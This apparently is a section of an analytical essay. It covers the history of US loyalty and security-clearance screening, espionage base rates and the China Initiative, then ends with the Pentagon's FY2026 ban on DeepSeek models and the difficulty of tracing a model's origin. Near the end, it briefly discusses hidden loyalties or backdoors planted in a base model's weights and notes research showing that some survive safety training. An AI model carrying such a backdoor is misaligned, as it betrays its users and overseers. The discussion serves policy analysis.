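The makeup of the Signal Corps workforce is part of the explanation. Private laboratories such as Bell Labs often refused to hire Jews before the war, so many Jewish scientists had gone to work for the Corps. City College's student body was also largely Jewish, so an officer who went after Rosenberg's classmates there would have suspended mostly Jews even without intending to.

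The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, suspected that prejudice had played a part in the suspensions. Its investigators concluded that one key security officer was anti-Semitic and had been slow to clear Jewish employees but quick to clear others, though they could not prove that this had led to the suspensions. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Army Says No Basis for ADL Bias Charge in Monmouth Cases*, the League asked the Army to examine the files of 600 employees and see whether officers had ignored similar information about Christians. That comparison could have largely settled the question. The Army replied that the charge had no basis, and the League never learned whether anyone had looked at the files.

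Of the 42 employees, 40 eventually got their jobs back with back pay, the last six of them in 1958. The other two resigned. One physicist, Allan Weisner, was suspended three times over doubts about his father's loyalty and reinstated each time, his lawyer said in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish Physicist Reinstated by Army After Security Investigation*. The 40 reversals in 42 cases come closer to a measured error rate than most of the record of these programmes, although reinstatement does not prove that someone was loyal. Ritchie (2004), in *Are you now or have you ever been?*, adds that nobody who appeared before McCarthy's committee was jailed on an accusation McCarthy brought.

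The fort did have security problems. In 1946 a guard caught an employee named Coleman leaving the radar laboratories with secret documents, and a search of his room found 43 more, many of them marked classified. Time's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace* reports that Coleman told the hearings he had taken the documents home to study. Whatever his motive, this was evidence about his conduct, and it did not depend on where he had gone to college. Barr and Sarant had fled in 1950, three years before the suspensions. Monmouth Timeline's *The Soviet Spies of Fort Monmouth* credits them with founding the Soviet microelectronics industry.

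A marker could also be accurate and still be weak evidence about a person's loyalty. Annie Lee Moss, a Black communications clerk at the Pentagon, came under suspicion because an FBI informant had seen her name on a list of Communist Party members. Loyalty boards cleared her in 1949 and 1951. The Army suspended her when McCarthy took up the case, and later gave her a job in a finance office.

In 1958 a federal board confirmed that Moss's name had been on the Communist Party's rolls in the mid-1940s. Moss denied ever joining. Ethel Payne, a reporter who covered the case, recalled that the party recruited hard in Black neighbourhoods and sent Moss's husband free newspapers, which piled up on the back porch after he died. Moss's job was to relay coded messages that she could not read, and the Senate's history mentions no evidence that she leaked any.

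### Qian Xuesen

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen worked on military projects for a university, so the federal employee totals do not include him. He came from China to study in 1935, joined the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At the end of the war, the Army Air Forces sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun.

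In June 1950 the Army withdrew Qian's clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s. Investigators relied largely on his friendships with other scientists and on gatherings they took for party meetings. Qian denied membership and said the gatherings were social.

The accusation against Qian concerned his politics, but his nationality affected what happened next. He had applied for American citizenship in 1949, the year Communists took power in China, but he was still a Chinese citizen, so the United States could deport him. When he prepared to leave for China in the summer of 1950, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. Immigration authorities then ordered his deportation as a former Communist, while other officials refused to let him go because of what he knew. He lived under restrictions in Los Angeles for five years,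 until the Eisenhower administration let him leave in 1955 during negotiations over Americans held in China. From 1956 he led the development of China's missiles.

Qian's career after 1955 is poor evidence that the Army had been right about him, because he might have acted differently if it had kept him. By 1950 he had spent about a decade on American military research and was trying to become a citizen. A congressional committee presumed in a 1999 report that he had spied for China while in the United States. Iris Chang, who wrote the 1995 biography *Thread of the Silkworm*, disputed this and found no proof of espionage.

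Kimball, the Navy official who had wanted more power to remove security risks, thought Qian was far too valuable to lose to China. He later called the affair the stupidest thing the United States had ever done, and said Qian was no more a Communist than Kimball himself was. If Kimball was right, the screening gave China the scientist it needed. Banning an AI model cannot make it change sides in this way, although it might influence whom its developers work with.

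### What the Soviet telegrams showed

In 1943 Army codebreakers began work on telegrams between Moscow and Soviet officials abroad, a project later known as Venona. They eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages, most of them from the war years. In their 1999 book *Venona*, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 American citizens and residents who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. They knew the real names of about half. Some historians object that a mention in a Soviet officer's telegram does not prove that a person knowingly spied. Even so, the decrypts and other evidence show that Truman's officials faced a real threat, since Soviet agents had worked in the Treasury, the Justice Department, the wartime intelligence service and the atomic bomb project.

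The loyalty programmes were a late response to Soviet espionage. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in November 1945 and named dozens of her contacts. Moscow then suspended much of its work with its American agents. Many of those agents had already left the government when Truman signed his loyalty order in 1947. Harry Dexter White, for example, had moved from the Treasury to the International Monetary Fund in 1946.

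Investigators found the best-known remaining agents by other means. Kutler points out that the loyalty programme had missed Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department. Decrypted telegrams led the FBI to her in late 1948, and it arrested her the following March while she was meeting a Soviet official. Appeal courts later overturned her convictions because of how the FBI had gathered its evidence. The decrypts also exposed the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whose confession led investigators through two other spies to Julius Rosenberg.

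William Weisband, a linguist at the Army's codebreaking centre, had told Moscow about Venona. The FBI found him in 1950 through another Soviet agent whom the decrypts had identified. In all these cases, investigators started from evidence of specific contacts with Soviet intelligence.

The public record contains no clear case in which a loyalty board's routine file check first exposed a Soviet spy. According to Kutler, the Civil Service Commission acknowledged in 1954 that its own investigations had uncovered no communist or fellow traveller. That admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Commission had to hand cases to the FBI once it found signs of subversion. It had referred 1,615 cases in the first seven months of Eisenhower's programme.

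The boards could also fail when they had a good lead. Bentley had named William Remington, a Commerce Department economist, as one of her sources. A regional board ruled against him in 1948, but the Loyalty Review Board cleared him in 1949. A jury later convicted him of perjury for denying that he had given her secret information. The government kept the Venona telegrams secret until 1995, so no board could consider them in a case like this.

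The number of spies the programmes deterred is harder to estimate. Some of the 6,828 people who resigned or withdrew under Truman may have been agents, and other agents may never have applied. The Soviet Union also found it harder to recruit Americans after the war, but Bentley's defection, the decrypts and growing disillusionment with Stalin could also explain that.

Communist Party membership was a much better marker than most, because Soviet intelligence had recruited heavily through the party. But the party had about 75,000 members at its post-war height. Even if all 349 people in Haynes and Klehr's count had belonged to it at that time, fewer than 1 in 200 members would have been agents. The proportion was probably higher among members who had access to secrets, so keeping members out of sensitive jobs was a reasonable precaution. The boards went much further, and suspended engineers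 over contacts as slight as sharing a college class with someone or buying eggs from someone's wife.

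## How conduct replaced heritage in security clearances, and how far

Between 1955 and 1960, the Supreme Court and President Eisenhower reduced the number of employees who could lose their jobs without a hearing and gave accused people a better chance to answer. But these changes did not settle what the government could count as evidence of disloyalty, and an American can still be denied a security clearance or lose one because of a relative abroad.

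### New procedures, old evidence

The first ruling concerned John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine who advised a federal department and had no access to classified material. The department's board had cleared him, but the Loyalty Review Board reopened his case and ordered his dismissal. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that the Review Board had no authority to reopen a case that an employee had already won.

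In November 1953, Kendrick Cole's agency suspended him from his job as a food and drug inspector in New York over alleged Communist associations. It acted under a 1950 law that let the heads of certain agencies dismiss staff summarily "in the interest of the national security". Eisenhower's 1953 order had extended that power to every other agency. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law covered only people in sensitive positions, and nobody had found that Cole's position was sensitive. The justices did not decide whether his associations were good evidence about his loyalty.

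William Greene held a sensitive job as an aeronautical engineer and general manager of a private company that did military work. He lost his clearance over alleged Communist associations and sympathies. Annenberg Classroom's *Ability To Practice Chosen Profession Cannot Be Taken Away Without Due Process* traces the suspicion to his former wife. Greene was not allowed to question the witnesses against him. His company then dismissed him, and he could not find other work in his profession.

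Greene won his case, *Greene v. McElroy*, in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1959, but on narrow grounds. The justices held that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's job without letting him confront his accusers. Congress had funded the clearance programme, but the justices did not accept that as approval of its methods. They described the area as one of "questionable constitutionality" but did not rule on whether the methods were constitutional.

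Eisenhower supplied the missing authority in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865. The order gave contractors' employees a written statement of the reasons against them, a chance to reply and appear in person, and a right to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for some confidential informants. Under the order, refusing a clearance is a judgment about the national interest, not about the applicant's loyalty.

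The order is still in use. In a decision by the Department of Defense (2022), an administrative judge applied it to an applicant who had not overcome concerns about foreign influence.

### What today's guidelines ask about

Since June 2017, executive agencies have decided clearances under a single set of rules, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. The directive draws part of its legal authority from Eisenhower's 1953 order and keeps that order's "clearly consistent" standard almost word for word. Officials must resolve any doubt against the applicant.

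Adjudicators, the officials who decide, must consider both favourable and unfavourable information under 13 headings, including debt, drinking, drug use, honesty and the handling of secrets. They ask how serious and recent a person's conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether it was voluntary and whether it is likely to happen again. This is called the "whole-person concept", but a serious enough problem under one heading can still be sufficient for a refusal.

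The directive forbids discrimination by race, religion, national origin or sexual orientation. Including sexual orientation reversed the policy of the 1950s, and later figures support the change. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reviewed 148 Americans convicted of espionage up to 1998 and found six who were known to be gay. Homosexuality was not known to have been a significant factor in any of the cases.

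Guideline A, on allegiance to the United States, starts from the premise that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs. The Joint Board faced the same difficulty in 1943. The signs include involvement in espionage, sabotage or terrorism, and "association or sympathy" with people who commit such acts or with groups that use illegal means to influence the government. Association remains a ground for suspicion, although SEAD 4 does not rely on an Attorney General's list, and having once sat in a college class with Julius Rosenberg would be hard to fit under this guideline. Applicants can answer the suspicion by showing that they did not know of a group's unlawful aims and left when they learned of them, or that they took part briefly out of curiosity.

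Family background matters most under Guideline B, on foreign influence. A relative, friend or colleague abroad becomes a concern if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure, manipulation or inducement. Adjudicators also consider the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for their secrets. An applicant whose mother lives in Shanghai could therefore face different questions from one whose mother lives in Toronto, even if both phone home every Sunday. Henderson (2019), a clearance consultant, notes that the guideline particularly affects naturalised citizens and the children of immigrants.

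Like the wartime questions about judo and Buddhism, Guideline B does not mention ancestry but counts mostly against one group. Nobody could use a Nisei's religion to extract secrets, but the guideline addresses a plausible way for harm to happen. A foreign intelligence service can threaten a mother in Shanghai to get secrets from her child in Washington, whatever the child feels about China.

An applicant can overcome concerns about a foreign tie by showing that the contact is casual and infrequent, that the relative's position makes a conflict of interest unlikely, or that the applicant reported contacts promptly. The applicant can also show such "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties in the United States" that adjudicators can expect the applicant to put American interests first. Foreign property matters less if it is too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

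Judgments about foreign influence can go either way. In one case, a judge granted access to an applicant with ties to Afghanistan who had asked for a hearing (Department of Defense, 2017). In another, the applicant chose to rely on written evidence alone and lost (Department of Defense, 2018). Japanese Americans in 1942 had no such chance to rebut the suspicion before the Army removed them.

Guideline C, on foreign preference, has moved furthest towards conduct. According to ClearanceJobs (2017), it contained the only major change in the 2017 rules, which followed eight years of review. Previously, using the rights of a foreign citizenship could itself disqualify someone. Now neither dual citizenship nor the use of those rights is disqualifying unless it conflicts with American interests or the person tries to conceal it. Failing to report a foreign passport or taking a post in a foreign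 government can still count against an applicant.

Heritage can still prompt a security inquiry, but it no longer decides the outcome. An applicant with parents abroad has to explain those ties, and the explanation depends largely on conduct. This is a real improvement on the 1940s, though it requires explanations from immigrant families that most other applicants never have to give.

### People who change after they pass

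A clearance decision can be correct when it is made and wrong five years later. The Defense Department's personnel research centre (PERSEREC) has studied Americans who have spied since 1947. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) reports that at least 138 of 209 offenders held a clearance when they began spying. Some were probably already disloyal when investigators approved them, but others became spies later. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) reports that 57 of the 173 offenders then in the database had gone through a divorce, a death or some other upheaval in the six to eight months before they first tried to spy. Many loyal employees divorce too, so such an upheaval is a reason to pay attention and offer help, but hardly a reason to accuse anyone.

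Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years. They have largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other records alert officials to new problems. If a problem emerges, SEAD 4 directs adjudicators to consider whether the employee reported it voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and sought help, and whether to suspend access until they reach a decision.

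Continuous vetting checks conduct more often than the old system did, but like the file checks of 1947, it finds only what somebody has recorded. In 2011 Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student. He passed her classified information and listed her as a man on the forms where he had to declare foreign contacts. The false declaration was much better evidence against him than the relationship alone would have been, but the form couldn't look suspicious until someone discovered the truth.

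### How polygraphs fail

Some agencies also use polygraphs, which record breathing, heart rate and other responses while an examiner asks questions. In the National Research Council's example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results depend on whether examiners set the threshold low, to catch most of the spies, or high, to avoid flagging loyal staff.

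| | Set to catch most spies | Set to protect loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first setting, examiners flag about 200 innocent people for each spy they catch. At the second, they flag about 20 but miss four-fifths of the spies. Auditors who test AI models for hidden loyalties also have to choose how many false alarms to accept.

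The second setting gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but an examiner who passed everybody without using the machine would be right 99.9% of the time, because 9,990 of the 10,000 are loyal. Passing at the second setting also lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported that very few people failed their screening. The National Research Council concluded that programmes like these must miss most of the people who are being deceptive. It worried that officials who trusted the results would relax their other precautions.

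Real screening tests are probably less accurate than the figures in the table. All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy dealt with specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in which the liar knew exactly what to lie about. In screening, the examiner asks something general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee who remembers a careless remark at lunch may react more strongly than a spy who has practised. Cuban intelligence gave two of its American agents, Marta Velazquez and Ana Montes, practice polygraphs in 1985, according to Herbig's 2017 report. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and spied there until 2001. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow.

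The polygraph may still be useful. People sometimes confess during the examination, and others may decide not to spy, or not to apply, because they expect to be caught. These benefits come from people's belief that the polygraph works. The Council found no evidence that it produces more admissions than an inert machine that the examinee believes is real.

Officials responded to some of these problems. The Energy Department cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. SEAD 4 bars agencies from refusing a clearance solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts. A confession during the test can still count, since it is evidence of what the person did.

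### Whether foreign ties predict espionage

If heritage can still start an inquiry, it matters how well a foreign tie predicts the risk. Herbig's 2017 report divides the 209 offenders by when they began offending. Courts had convicted most of them, while others had defected, died or made deals with prosecutors. "Cultural ties" here means ties such as speaking the language of the country of origin at home or belonging to a club focused on that country.

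| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Naturalised citizens | 15 (22%) | 12 (16%) | 23 (34%) |
| Had foreign relatives | 36 (53%) | 18 (24%) | 31 (46%) |
| Had foreign business or professional contacts | 12 (18%) | 14 (19%) | 39 (58%) |
| Had foreign cultural ties | 6 (9%) | 11 (15%) | 34 (51%) |
| Divided loyalties were a motive | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |

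Professional contacts and cultural ties became much more common among offenders after 1990. The share of offenders with foreign relatives, however, was no higher than in the early Cold War. It fell in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets for money, and then regained most of that drop. These figures are rough because Herbig's counts combine offenders who had no foreign ties with those whose ties the researchers could not establish.

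Foreign birth and foreign relatives do seem to be associated with espionage. Naturalised citizens were about 6% of the US population in 2010, well below their share of recent offenders. Fischer found that 39% of offenders up to 1998 had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than he reported for cleared staff in general. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, including non-citizens and people who stole from companies. Of these, 890 (60%) were foreign-born.

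But all these figures give the share of spies who had a foreign tie, and not the predictive value, the share of people with a foreign tie who are spies. Imagine a cleared workforce of 4 million, about the size of the American one, with 40 spies in it. That is close to the 37 people in Herbig's latest group who held clearances when they started. Suppose half the spies have foreign relatives, and so do a fifth of everyone else:

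- Of about 800,000 people with foreign relatives, 20 are spies, or 1 in 40,000.
- Of about 3.2 million people without foreign relatives, 20 are spies, or 1 in 160,000.

The tie quadruples the risk, but only 1 in 40,000 people who have it is disloyal. Even if there were ten times as many spies as this assumes, because the rest had escaped detection, the rate would be about 1 in 4,000. An adjudicator could reasonably ask someone with relatives abroad a few more questions, but not presume that the person was disloyal. Nowrasteh's count supports the same conclusion. His 890 spies over 30 years amount to about 1 in 50,000 of the roughly 45 million foreign-born residents the United States had in 2019.

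Prosecutors' choices also affect the statistics. Since 2001, they have charged many more people with acting as unregistered agents of a foreign government, an offence that requires less proof of intent than espionage does. Some of those people never had access to secrets and passed on only public information. Because these charges inherently involve links to another country, bringing more of them would raise the share of offenders with foreign ties even if nothing else had changed. Closer surveillance of people with foreign ties would also raise it. Herbig's 2008 report warns that its chart of active spies may reveal more about prosecutions than about espionage.

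Fischer found that in most cases an offender's foreign relative played no part in the recruitment, and usually came from or lived in a friendly country. Offenders recruited by foreign intelligence services were more likely to have foreign relatives (21 of 30) than volunteers were. That fits the concern behind Guideline B, but volunteers outnumbered those recruits by about three to one.

Divided loyalty does not require a foreign background either. It was a motive for 30 offenders since 1990, 13 of whom were born in the United States. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years without taking money because they believed in its revolution. Frederick Hamilton, a technician at the American embassy in Peru, gave Ecuador secret reports on the Peruvian military because he thought they would prevent a war. Herbig cautioned in a 2017 report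 against attributing the rise in divided loyalties only to naturalised citizens.

Joel Brenner, then the top US counterintelligence official, was less careful with the earlier data. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* quotes him calling dual loyalty "a problem we haven't seen on such a scale since the Revolution". In the 2008 report he was commenting on, dual loyalty was the sole or main motive of 17 people over about 17 years. The Washington Times (2008) reported Herbig's own view that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show real trends. At the time, intelligence agencies were relaxing their rules to recruit more Americans born abroad, because they needed speakers of Middle Eastern and Central Asian languages.

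The guidelines on conduct rest on the same sort of statistics. Debt was part of the reason for spying in about a third of Herbig's 2008 cases in each period, yet almost nobody in debt becomes a spy, so debt by itself is also a weak marker. Judging people by their debts is fairer than judging them by their foreign relatives, mainly because people usually have some control over their debts and can do something about them. Evidence of disloyal conduct itself, such as a copied document or a hidden meeting with a foreign handler, is far stronger than any of these markers, but investigators rarely have it when they decide whether to grant a clearance.

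### The China Initiative

In November 2018, while clearance officials were using the new guidelines, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions organised around a single country. Attorney General Jeff Sessions presented it as an answer to what he called "fraud, theft and strong-arm tactics" by China. The threat was real. FBI Director Christopher Wray told Congress in April 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases with links to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). Wray had also warned that China used researchers and graduate students as "non-traditional collectors", which directed attention towards universities.

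Some of the prosecutions involved real espionage. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. He had approached an engineer at GE Aviation, and FBI agents then used that contact to lure him to Belgium. The investigators had started from a specific contact with an intelligence service, as they had with the Soviet spies of the 1940s.

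The department never published a complete list of the cases. MIT Technology Review compiled its own in December 2021, which AAJA Voices, a news project of the Asian American Journalists Association, summarises as at least 150 defendants in 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About three-quarters of the cases had not produced a conviction by then, but some were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so this figure is not a failure rate.

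The results at universities were worse. The Justice Department brought 12 prosecutions against people at academic institutions in nearly three years and obtained four convictions, according to its figures in the Los Angeles Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the government presented no evidence of economic espionage in any of the four. Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen indicted academics and found more dismissals than convictions. Most of the charges were about errors in government paperwork or false statements to investigators.

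Gang Chen, a Chinese-born professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of the academics. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese affiliations out of an application for an Energy Department grant. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reports that more than 170 MIT professors signed a letter in his support and that MIT paid for his defence. He spent nearly a year on leave. In January 2022 an Energy Department official told prosecutors that Chen had not been required to disclose the affiliations, and they dropped the case two weeks later.

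According to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*, this was one of eight cases against Chinese-born researchers that the department dropped within about a year. Other defendants had less help from their employers. The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu after his February 2020 arrest for fraud, and rehired him only after a judge threw out the charges.

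All these scientists were formally charged over their conduct, but the initiative's focus on China determined whose conduct prosecutors examined. An omission on a grant form is weak evidence of espionage, because busy academics leave things out for many reasons and the rules were often unclear. If investigators check the forms of people with Chinese ties more closely than everyone else's, they will find more offences among people with those ties even if all scientists are equally careless.

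Attorney General Merrick Garland told Congress in October 2021 that the Justice Department never investigated or prosecuted people because of their ethnicity or country of origin. The share of defendants with Chinese heritage does not refute him, because if Chinese intelligence mainly recruits people of Chinese heritage, a fair campaign against Chinese espionage would also charge mostly such people. That defence works for cases like Xu's but is much weaker for cases about paperwork. To test it, investigators would have to compare how prosecutors treated these defendants and scientists who had failed to report similar positions in, for example, Germany or Israel. The Anti-Defamation League had asked the Army for the same kind of comparison at Fort Monmouth.

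The suspicion also predated the China Initiative, so ending that programme would not by itself prevent more mistaken charges. In 2015 the government accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sharing a sensitive technology called a pocket heater with China, and later dropped the case. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two civil liberties lawyers, describe the charges as based on entirely incorrect facts.

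In February 2022 Matt Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, announced the end of the China Initiative. He said an internal review had found no sign of bias, but he accepted that grouping cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and that scientists had become afraid to collaborate. The department moved the work into a wider strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. In cases about research grants, Olsen's division would now consider the evidence of intent, any link to national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough.

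## The Defense Department's ban on Chinese AI and the difficulty of saying where a model comes from

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Defense Department to remove models made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its systems, under Section 1532 of the annual defense act for fiscal 2026. No test result can reverse the ban, although an engineer with a mother in Shanghai can still get a security clearance by explaining the relationship. The rule is easy to apply to DeepSeek's own releases but much harder to apply to a product that combines work from several countries, as some American products now do.

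### What Section 1532 requires

Congress banned AI from a small group of companies and let the Secretary of Defense decide whether to ban AI from a much larger group. The provision, reproduced online in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary 30 days from enactment, until mid-January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term covers any AI from DeepSeek or from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. It also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20%, and any "successor" AI, though Congress did not define a successor.

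A company can fall into the larger group, "covered artificial intelligence companies", in three ways. It may be domiciled in a covered nation, which according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) means China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It may appear on the government's combined list of export and sanctions restrictions, or on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. Or a covered nation may have "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence over it. For these companies, the Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance to exclude AI that the Secretary judged a risk to national security.

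Summaries of the law often omit this distinction. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 1532 as prohibiting systems from covered nations in general. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, treats the larger group as part of the definition of covered AI. As written, the section does not stop the department from using Alibaba's Qwen models or Moonshot AI's Kimi models unless the Secretary decides to exclude them.

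Contractors may not use DeepSeek's or High Flyer's AI on defence contracts, but they may use it in work for other customers. If the Secretary excludes another company's AI, contractors must stop using that in defence work too. Freshfields expects the government to make contractors, and subcontractors far down the supply chain, certify that they comply. A false certificate could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. A careful contractor therefore has to find out who funded a model's developer, but the words "funded by" and "supported by" set no minimum amount.

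The Secretary can waive the bans case by case for scientific research, national security testing and analysis, counterterrorism and other military operations, and mission-critical work. A military laboratory could use a waiver to examine a DeepSeek model for years and find nothing wrong, and the model would still be banned. The Secretary could consider test results when deciding whether to exclude another Chinese company's AI, but the law does not require any test.

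A company can sometimes escape the ownership test. The term "unmitigated" comes from the government's industrial security programme, which allows a foreign-owned company to do classified work if, for example, it puts approved American directors in charge. Such an arrangement could change the company's status without changing its model.

Congress put testing in a different part of the same act. Section 1533 requires the department to develop a standard way of assessing the performance, documentation and security of the AI models it uses (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The method is due by June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems by January 2028. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year, or used only for research and testing, don't count as major. Another provision requires a security policy that covers data poisoning and jailbreaks in all the department's AI,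 whichever country it comes from. A DeepSeek model could do well under both provisions and still be banned under Section 1532.

### A list with one way off it

The proposed *No Adversarial AI Act*, which Representative John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2025, would apply to the whole executive branch. It would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that reviews risks in what the government buys, 60 days to list all AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The White House budget office would publish the list, and the council would update it at least every 180 days.

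Agencies would then have to "review and consider" removing listed AI. This requirement is weaker than the ban on DeepSeek but would cover far more models. Agency heads could make exceptions for much the same purposes as under Section 1532, after notifying the budget office and Congress.

The owner of a listed model could ask the council to remove it by certifying, with supporting information, that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it. The council would have to check the evidence and agree. This is better than the treatment of organisations in the 1940s, which were put on the Attorney General's list without warning or a hearing. But the owner could dispute only the model's origin, as if a Japanese American detained in 1942 could win release only by proving that the family came from Korea. Even excellent evidence that a Chinese model was harmless would not get it off the list.

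In August 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) defines a "foreign adversary" as one of the four covered nations. It defines a "foreign adversary entity" as a company based in one of those nations, or one in which their citizens, firms or governments hold at least 20%. But the list would cover only AI that a "foreign adversary" develops. Read literally, it would include models that the Chinese government built and leave out those of private companies such as DeepSeek. The sponsors can't have meant that, but the mistake is easy to make if one already thinks of a Chinese company and the Chinese state as the same actor.

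Neither version became part of the fiscal 2026 act. In addition to Section 1532, the act required the Director of National Intelligence to have DeepSeek removed from intelligence agencies' systems.

The next defence act was still unfinished in late 2026. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. In September, the watchdog group POGO noted that senators had failed, in a 50 to 46 vote, to bring their own version to the floor, and that the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text. On 17 November, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), the former congressman Todd Tiahrt was still calling for a vote.

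The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as it came out of committee, would extend the same approach to hardware. It would ban the department from buying humanoid robots that foreign adversaries produce, develop or control, and keep some foreign companies' internet-connected vehicles off department property.

### An American product on a Chinese base

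Anysphere, a San Francisco company, makes the popular coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. Soon afterwards a user noticed the name Kimi in an identifier returned by Cursor's service. The company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 had gone into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

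Composer 2 is American if origin means the developer's country, since an American company did the final training and sells the model. Ownership also suggests an American origin, because Anysphere's best-known investors are American firms. Both facts are useful to a buyer worried about data. China's intelligence law gives Beijing no direct power over a company in San Francisco, and running a copy of Kimi on American servers sends nothing to Moonshot.

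If the base model determines origin, Composer 2 is Chinese. The base model matters because Moonshot trained the original parameters and could have planted a hidden loyalty in them. Robinson's figure of a quarter does not measure that risk, because planting a backdoor can take very little training, and researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that some backdoors survive later safety training. Cursor's much larger share of the training may have overwritten anything Moonshot planted, or it may have only improved the model's coding. Nobody has published evidence that Moonshot planted anything.

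The training data comes from more than one country. American security agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, partly on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If they are right, some of what Composer 2 learned originated in California, passed to Moonshot in Beijing, and then returned to California.

Section 1532 does not ban Composer 2, because Moonshot has no known link to High Flyer. But Moonshot is a covered AI company because it is based in China, so the Secretary could exclude Kimi. If that happened, contractors would have to decide whether Composer 2 was still AI that Moonshot had "developed". The No Adversarial AI Act would probably not cover Composer 2 either, since agencies would review AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity, and Anysphere provides the model.

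DeepSeek trained a set of small models on the answers of its large model R1. They are banned because DeepSeek made them, even those built on Meta's American Llama models. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove Chinese censorship and released it as R1 1776. The text of the law does not make clear whether that model still counts as DeepSeek's, or as a successor.

| Model | Who finished it | Base model | Firm ban under Section 1532 |
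|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek V3, China | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek, China | Llama, United States | Yes |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity, United States | DeepSeek R1, China | Unclear |
| Composer 2 | Anysphere, United States | Kimi K2.5, China | No |

A backdoor in the original parameters is the same kind of concern for Composer 2 and R1 1776, but the law treats the two models differently because different Chinese companies built their bases. Someone worried instead about what the last developer did would find the ban on DeepSeek's Llama model sensible and Composer 2 acceptable. Congress did not say which concern it had in mind.

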